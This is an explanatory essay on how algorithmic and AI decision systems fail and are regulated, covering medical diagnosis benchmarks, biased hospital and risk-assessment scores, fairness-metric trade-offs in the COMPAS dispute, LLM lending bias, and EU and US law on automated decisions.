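The gaps are even larger in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The method comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. The system or the physician starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the system or physician asks for.

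MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of these cases correctly, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80.3%, against 46.8% for the physicians. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost a half to a third as much as those the physicians chose.

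Much of the systems' accuracy comes from the underlying language models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the difficult cases right with a short prompt. Microsoft's panel added about four percentage points and saved roughly $3,000 of an estimated $8,400 in costs per case. It did not clearly improve results on the emergency cases.

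The physicians worked alone, though hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The emergency comparison is closer to ordinary practice, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that it used only patients who were admitted and had a clear final diagnosis. Such a test can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for unnecessary treatment. Clinicians also rechecked the official diagnosis in 71 cases and corrected 13, so in the other cases some answers marked wrong may be right, and some marked right may be wrong. When a file did not contain the answer to a question, the Gatekeeper could make one up.

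Researchers are starting to gather evidence from real patients. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, reports that an older OpenAI model also did better than doctors when a Harvard team tested it on the records of 76 emergency patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care. The studies so far show that AI can beat generalists at reaching a diagnosis from written information, but they don't yet show that patients end up healthier.

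### The wrong target

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at one large teaching hospital. The software predicted well how much each patient's care would cost. If a patient's predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically considered them for the programme.

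At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they found it harder to get care, so a correct prediction of cost made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

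The researchers found the fault by counting chronic illnesses among patients with the same score. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would never have revealed it. A hospital could have made the same count from its own records before it started using the software. The developer repeated the count on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. This was an experiment on the developer's data, so it doesn't show which version hospitals went on to use.

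### Missing outcomes

A bank, like a parole board, never learns how the people it refused would have behaved. This missing information can distort both a model and the tests of its accuracy.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records on paper. A parole board interviews them and releases the 40 who make the best impression, of whom eight reoffend. If it had released the other 60, 30 of them would have reoffended. The true reoffending rate for this record is 38%, but the data cover only the 40 who were released, so the recorded rate is 20%. A model trained on these data will predict a 20% risk for the next prisoner with this record, and that prediction will look accurate when tested on past releases. If the board then relies on the score and stops interviewing, the prisoners it releases with this record will reoffend at nearly twice the predicted rate.

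The lenient-judge comparison is one way to detect this. A lender can test for it more directly by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and seeing who repays. The lender loses some money on bad loans but finds out whether its refusals are justified. A parole board could hardly do the same with prisoners it considers dangerous. Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote in 2021 that such checks were not yet standard practice before agencies started using a tool.

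Even a perfect estimate of what a released person would do leaves something out. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups according to what would happen with and without cash bail, a payment that a defendant must make to get out of jail:

| | No new arrest with bail | New arrest with bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest without bail** | Safe | Backlash: bail makes things worse |
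| **New arrest without bail** | Preventable | Hopeless: bail makes no difference |

An ordinary risk score gives the same high number to defendants whom bail would keep from committing a crime and to those who would commit one either way, although bail helps only with the first group. It also can't separate defendants who would stay out of trouble either way from those whom bail would make more likely to offend. In a randomised trial in Utah, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants and not for others. Among defendants whom the assessment would have recommended for release but whose judge did not see it, 9.8% of those released had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those from whom the judge demanded cash bail. These raw figures are consistent with judges having spotted riskier defendants, but also with bail having made people lose their jobs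 and become more likely to commit crimes.

Imai and colleagues try to separate them by adjusting for everything the judges could read. They can do this in Utah because judges there make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. Most parole boards meet the prisoner, so a researcher with the same files would still lack what the board saw and heard.

### A new setting

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, developed a model to warn of sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient stays at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but for years there was little independent evidence about how well it worked.

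*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. When comparing a patient who had sepsis with one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

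At the threshold tested, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or two-thirds. Only 843 of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, so 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had often noticed the sepsis already. The model flagged just 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

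The different hospital explains only part of the gap, because the Michigan team also used a stricter clinical definition of sepsis. Measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did no better than guessing on predictions made before doctors had started to act on their own suspicions. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order certain tests, and those orders can raise the model's score. A model can therefore look accurate in old records even if it flags only patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

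A hospital can test a model by running it for a few months with the alerts hidden from staff, then comparing its early scores with what happened to the patients. Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. These changes deal with the main weakness, but each hospital then has a slightly different model, so good results at one are weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Patients and treatments also change over time, which can make even a locally trained model less accurate.

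### A group's record applied to one person

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still had to produce A-level grades, which decide who gets into which university. For a subject with more than about 15 students at a school, the calculation went roughly like this:

1. Teachers ranked the students from best to worst. They also predicted a grade for each one, but the formula did not use these predictions for large classes.
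2. Ofqual looked up the school's grades in that subject for the previous three years. Suppose that 10% of students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C, 15% a D and 5% a U, which is a fail.
3. It adjusted these shares if the new class had done better or worse than its predecessors in exams at age 16. If those earlier results predicted As for 15% of the new class but only 10% of the old ones, the share of As rose by five points. Suppose that the share of Cs fell by the same amount.
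4. It gave out the grades in rank order. In a class of 20, the top three students got an A, the next six a B, the next seven a C, the next three a D and the last one a U.
5. It made small changes across the country to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

The student at the bottom failed because about one in 20 students at that school usually failed. The teacher might have expected a C, and nothing the student had written showed otherwise. An outstanding student could also lose out if the school had few good results in the past. Students in very small classes got their teachers' predicted grades instead, because those classes had too few past results to be reliable. These predictions tended to be generous, which helped private schools, where small classes are common.

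When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Four days later, after protests, the government let students have whichever grade was higher. The share of grades at A or above then rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Ofqual had been right that teachers' predictions would push grades up, but its method kept the national totals steady by giving individual students grades that nobody could justify to them.

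Ofqual had evidence of the weakness beforehand. It had tested the method on 2019 students, whose real grades it knew, and in many subjects the method got the exact grade right for only about 60% of them. Even this figure overstated the method's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and instead ranked students by their actual exam marks, which did not exist in 2020. Nobody tried to repair the formula. Teachers decided the grades in 2021, and exams returned in 2022.

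### Unstable answers

Burgess's point score always gives the same result for the same facts, but a language model may not, because it responds to the wording of a case as well as its content. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors and extra spaces or making the patient sound less certain. The edits made the four models they tested, including GPT-4, about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home.

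In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave written medical cases directly to chatbot models, which named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who talked to the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, partly because they left out important details. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, an emergency, and the chatbot told one to get urgent help and the other to lie down in a dark room.

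These models are now old, and their successors are considerably better at diagnosis. But a model's average score can rise while its answers to a few cases still change with the wording. Developers can measure this by submitting each case in a dozen wordings and counting how often the recommendation changes. A hospital could do the same during use and pass a case to a doctor whenever the answers differ. That would catch unstable answers, but not an error that the model makes in every wording.

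### Shared errors

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected everywhere. If they all use the same model with the same threshold, the chance is one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

Even before AI, different employers' hiring mistakes were partly related, because recruiters share prejudices and read the same résumés. Employers that use different AI models may also make more of the same mistakes than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even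 when they came from different companies. Progress in AI may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while concentrating those that remain on the same people.

The same concern applies to systems like MAI-DxO, in which several agents discuss a case. If the agents all run on one language model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent doctors.

An employer or a bank can't discover shared errors alone, because it sees only its own refusals. Someone has to combine decisions from many organisations and check whether more people are refused by all of them than chance would predict. Vendors that serve many clients already hold much of this data, but they have little commercial reason to check for shared errors.

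## Unequal errors between groups

A system can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. People disagree about how to measure this because there are several reasonable criteria, and a system usually can't meet them all at once.

### Three ways to compare groups

The simplest comparison is between selection rates. If a parole system flags 30% of Black prisoners and 30% of white prisoners, their selection rates are equal. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the prisoners did later, so it works even when refusing parole hides the outcome. American employment guidelines from 1978 use a version of it, treating a group's hiring rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. But a careless system can pass this test, since a board that studied white prisoners' files and drew lots for Black prisoners could flag 30% of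 both.

Equal error rates take outcomes into account. Both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Calibration within groups means that risk scores match actual outcomes in each group, so about 30% of the people scored at 30% risk have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a system that flags people instead of scoring them, the nearest equivalent is that its flags are right equally often in both groups.

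### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be a group's base rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. Let PPV (the positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome and the system correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 60% of flags are right, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

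FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose both are 60%:

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 120/700 = 17% | 200/500 = 40% |

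A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the second group. The selection rates also differ, with 30% of the first group flagged and 50% of the second.

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states the general result that when two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a system whose flags are right equally often in both groups can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

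Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people without the outcome (call it *x*), and the same average score in both groups for people with it (*y*). If a group's scores are calibrated, their average must equal its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. This rearranges to:

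*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

With two different values of *p*, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone who would reoffend then has a score of 100% and everyone else has 0%, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

A developer can equalize error rates between groups, but flags will then be more reliable for one group than for the other. If the second group in the table had a false positive rate of 17% and the system still caught 60% of its true cases, the system would produce 300 correct flags and about 86 wrong ones for that group. Flags would then be right 78% of the time in that group and 60% in the other, so a board that knew this would have reason to take flags in the second group more seriously. Developers usually bring error rates closer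 by giving each group its own threshold, which means two prisoners with the same 34% risk can get different decisions because of their race.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known because of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there with their criminal records over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

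| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those without a new arrest who had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those with a new arrest who had a lower-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk scores followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, responded by pointing to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

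Both calculations are correct for these data. Under the formula, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate, and the full ratio is 1.9. However, Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that when ProPublica could not follow people for a full two years, it kept those who had a new arrest and left out those who did not, so the data contained too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from about 45% to 36% and makes flags look less reliable, but leaves the error rates nearly unchanged.

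Northpointe's best argument is that a judge has to act on the score without knowing the outcome, so a given score should mean the same thing for everyone. Equalising error rates can also do harm. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) simulated jailing 30% of the Broward defendants. Compared with a single threshold, equalising false positive rates would have raised violent crime by an estimated 7%, and about 14% of those jailed would have been released under the single threshold.

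On the other side, a wrong flag harms someone who would have done nothing, and reliable flags on other people don't help that person. The base rates also count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for arrests and still exaggerate how much crime Black defendants commit. This is a bigger worry for drug offences than for murder, because police have more choice about whom to search for drugs.

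Calibration can hide deliberate discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a lender that ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them only by neighbourhood. Even if the scores match each neighbourhood's average default rate, the lender will refuse reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

Which kind of equality matters most depends partly on what a flag leads to, and more data can't settle it. Unequal false positive rates are a serious objection when a flag leads to jail, but when it leads to extra nursing or job training, the people it misses have the stronger complaint.

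### Removing race or sex from the data

COMPAS drew on a questionnaire of 137 questions, none of which asked about race. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more earlier arrests and uses no other information. If half of one group and 30% of another have that many, the model will flag the groups at different rates even though group membership isn't an input. A model with more inputs can also partly infer race from postcodes, schools and employers, even if the developer has removed race itself. Removing those inputs too makes the model less accurate, and combinations of the remaining ones may still reveal the group.

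Removing a characteristic from a risk score can be unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because it made the score more accurate. American credit law, by contrast, forbids lenders to decide on the basis of sex.

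Testing whether error rates differ between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses when they test their models. These estimates are often wrong about individuals but can reveal a large gap in error rates across thousands of applicants.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

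A lender that finds a gap doesn't have to choose between keeping its model and adopting quotas, because many different models can predict default almost equally well. It can look for one that treats the groups less unequally:

1. It measures the accuracy of its present model and each group's approval rate.
2. It builds many variants by dropping inputs, combining them differently, predicting a different outcome or adding a penalty for unequal results during training.
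3. It tests each variant on applicants whose records it did not use to build the models.
4. Among the variants that meet its business needs, it picks one with a smaller gap.

Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. A variant approves 59% and 47%, a ratio of 0.80, and raises the expected default rate among borrowers from 5.0% to 5.1%. The variant doesn't use race as an input and applies one formula and one threshold to everybody, although the lender considered race when choosing between the models.

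*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that lenders and employers should have to search for models that reduce the gap between groups, since otherwise they may accept a gap that serves no purpose. It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Upstart, a lending company that considers borrowers' education, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fairness. The firm's final report, in 2024, described an impasse over whether Upstart should adopt a somewhat less accurate model that reduced the gap.

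A search can also mislead developers, because the best of a thousand variants may owe some of its apparent advantage to luck in the test data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to make its Smart Check system fair. The system estimated which welfare applications were likely to contain errors or fraud and should be investigated. The city wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Amsterdam used a model that staff could inspect, left out nationality and other sensitive information, consulted outside experts, and tested the model for bias before using it on anyone.

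*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's attempt to build a fair AI system for welfare. The system's first version learned from about 3,400 earlier welfare investigations and wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers largely removed this gap in their tests by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less.

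In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, and Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city could have adjusted the weights again, but after spending roughly €500,000 without seeing the tool's main benefit, it ended the project.

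Reweighting corrects the errors in one set of old cases. New applicants may differ from them, and the people caseworkers chose to investigate were never a random sample of applicants. Equal error rates also wouldn't have answered the objection of a representative council of welfare recipients, which had opposed the idea from the start, arguing that the city was treating people who needed help as suspects.

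### Language models and loan applications

Researchers can test a language model directly by giving it the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race. Differences in base rates can't explain a gap between the two results, because the applications are otherwise identical.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) used real American mortgage data to ask several leading models of the time whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models treated Black applicants worse on average. In the main experiment, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. When the researchers told the main model to use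 no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%.

Other tests have found bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on a range of decisions, including loans, and found that it favoured women and non-white people in some settings and disfavoured older people. Instructing a model to avoid bias may not be a reliable remedy. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested hiring decisions and found that such instructions stopped working well when the test included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

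These models are old, and the results may not hold for their successors. The direction of the bias changes with the model, the task and the prompt, so a lender would have to repeat the paired test on its own system, with its own forms, whenever any of those three changed.

### The American credit rule

An American lender's legal risk from such gaps now depends on the type of loan and the state. In the 1971 employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer had required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the jobs. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, applied the same idea to lending and called it the "effects test". A lender could defend a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business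 need, unless a less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Supreme Court has relied on statutory wording about results when allowing disparate-impact claims. Employment law covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and housing law covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but has no such phrase about results. The 1977 rule relied on congressional committee reports, including one in which a Senate committee told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB considers these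 reports too weak to outweigh the text. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral fact as a proxy for race.

Supporters of the old rule read the same words differently. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, three years before Congress passed the credit act. The act also requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replies that there are degrees of intent.

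The opponents' best textual argument comes from housing law. One section on property loans forbids discrimination in much the same terms as the credit act, with no phrase about results, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the section also exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if it banned only intentional discrimination. The credit act has no such exemption, but Congress added the one in housing law long after the original prohibition, so it is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

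The Bureau's strongest policy argument is that a lender afraid of liability has to track results by race and adjust its policies until the gap shrinks, which may amount to the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids. The Bureau also fears that lenders will avoid new methods that would widen access to credit overall. Opponents reply that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that approving one borrower doesn't require refusing another.

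The strongest argument for the effects test is that a model has no intentions. A developer can leave out race, choose the wrong outcome to predict and harm a group without anyone meaning to, as happened with the hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness. If borrowers had to prove intent, they would probably lose, and a lender that never tests for a gap would be safer than one that finds a gap and keeps its model, whose knowledge could be used as evidence against it. The Bureau's constitutional concern is more convincing against separate thresholds than against a search for alternatives, which ends with one formula for everyone. But even that search involves choosing a model partly for its racial results.

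The change has already affected enforcement. The CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under housing law, but for credit cards, car loans and business loans, borrowers have to rely mostly on state law. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their policies, but it declined to give guidance in the rule.

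Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. Mondaq (2026) notes that they did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule in the meantime. Before the court considers what the statute means, the plaintiffs may have to show that they are entitled to sue. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that organisations can sue only if the rule directly interferes with their core activities. The plaintiffs say that it does, because lenders will stop working with the Alliance on reducing disparate impact. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the CFPB urged the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely a disagreement about policy. The last written arguments are due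 on 12 January 2027.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They argue that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not properly address objections, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). The court could strike down the rule on the last ground without deciding whether the credit act covers disparate impact.

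Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still argue in an individual case that the act covers effects. For the same reason, winning these suits might not protect the effects test for long. According to Mondaq, the question will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

### Illinois and the states

From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744* forbids lenders to use "criteria or methods" that have discriminatory effects. The term "criteria or methods" includes whole groups of policies. The act does not mention AI, but the National Law Review (2026) expects it to cover credit scoring models and automated underwriting. A practice with a discriminatory effect is unlawful if it isn't necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, or if another practice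 with a less discriminatory effect could serve that interest.

The lender has to prove that no such alternative exists, whereas in employment cases under the same act the person complaining has to show that one does. This matters a great deal for machine-learned models, because a lender that has tried a thousand variants still can't rule out a better one. The act also doesn't expressly require the alternative to be reasonable or cost-effective. Courts may read in some limit, since otherwise a lender could almost never be sure it had complied.

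AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, opposed the bill as ambiguous and subjective, and argued that federal law had protected borrowers well for 50 years. That argument was stronger when federal law still included the effects test. The best argument for Illinois's approach to the burden of proof is that the lender has the data, model and staff to run a search, while a refused borrower has none.

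A case in New Jersey may show whether states can do this. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued over a similar state rule that also makes housing lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Mondaq's *Mortgage Trade Group Challenges New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* reports the association's two main claims, that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal housing and credit laws override it. If either claim succeeds, lenders could use it against the Illinois act too.

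## Which decisions the law covers

Discrimination law applies to a loan refusal whether a person or a model made it. Laws written specifically for automated decisions must define how much software has to influence a decision before the law applies, because almost every bank, hospital and employer uses software at some point in a decision, even if only to open a file. These laws must also define which decisions are serious enough to cover, but there is less disagreement about that, and most include credit, jobs, education and health care.

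EU data protection law covers decisions that are *solely automated*. California's rules cover software that *replaces or substantially replaces* human decision-making, and Colorado's new law covers software that *materially influences* a decision. The EU AI Act mostly defines its scope by listing uses rather than by how much the software contributes to a decision.

### Solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or significantly affect the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out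 that the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, since a bank that buys a score and has an employee sign the refusal can say that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the inputs and their weights. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

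In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Its main reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted, the credit agency SCHUFA would owe the loan applicant, OQ, no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, even if bank staff were involved.

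The judgment closes one gap but makes the agency's duties depend on how other companies behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a certain score and another refuses 55%. The agency sends both banks the same score, but it probably counts as a decision at the first and not at the second. The Court gave no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, and whether one of the exceptions allowed it.

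The largest penalty for automated decisions so far concerns work. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not properly informed drivers about them. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights association made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator.

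Uber will appeal, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If so, the timing of the review and what the reviewer does will matter. A person who looks at a case a week after the suspension may restore the account, but software alone decided that the driver would earn nothing that week. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic.

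### Replacing human judgment

California's privacy regulator finished its rules in 2025, and businesses that already use covered systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the regulator dropped those words after businesses objected. The final rules cover software that substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the software's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

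California's test is close to the European one, except that it specifies what the human has to do, while the GDPR leaves that to regulators and courts. A business that trains its staff to meet California's three conditions can be fairly confident that its system is outside the rules.

The rules also cover fewer organisations than their list of decisions suggests, because they are part of a consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall out of scope for that reason alone. That law covers only for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. It also exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so much of the data in an ordinary bank's loan file is exempt even though the rules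 list lending as a significant decision.

### Material influence

Colorado passed a much broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never applied it. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. President Trump then singled out the act as excessive regulation in an executive order, and an AI developer filed a federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined (Holland & Knight, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act drops the old act's impact assessments, risk management programmes and duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, 2026), and concentrates on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge bad outcomes.

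The test also changed. The 2024 act required only that an AI system assist a decision and be capable of altering the result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* now requires the output to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and to actually affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision. It excludes incidental and clerical uses.

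This test is hard to apply when the person and the machine agree. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and an employee who has read the file refuses it. On one reading, the model affected the outcome only if the employee would otherwise have approved the loan, which nobody can establish for a single case. On the other, it is enough that the employee saw the recommendation, because seeing it changed how the bank made the decision. The act's list of verbs supports the second reading, but the words "affects the outcome" support the first.

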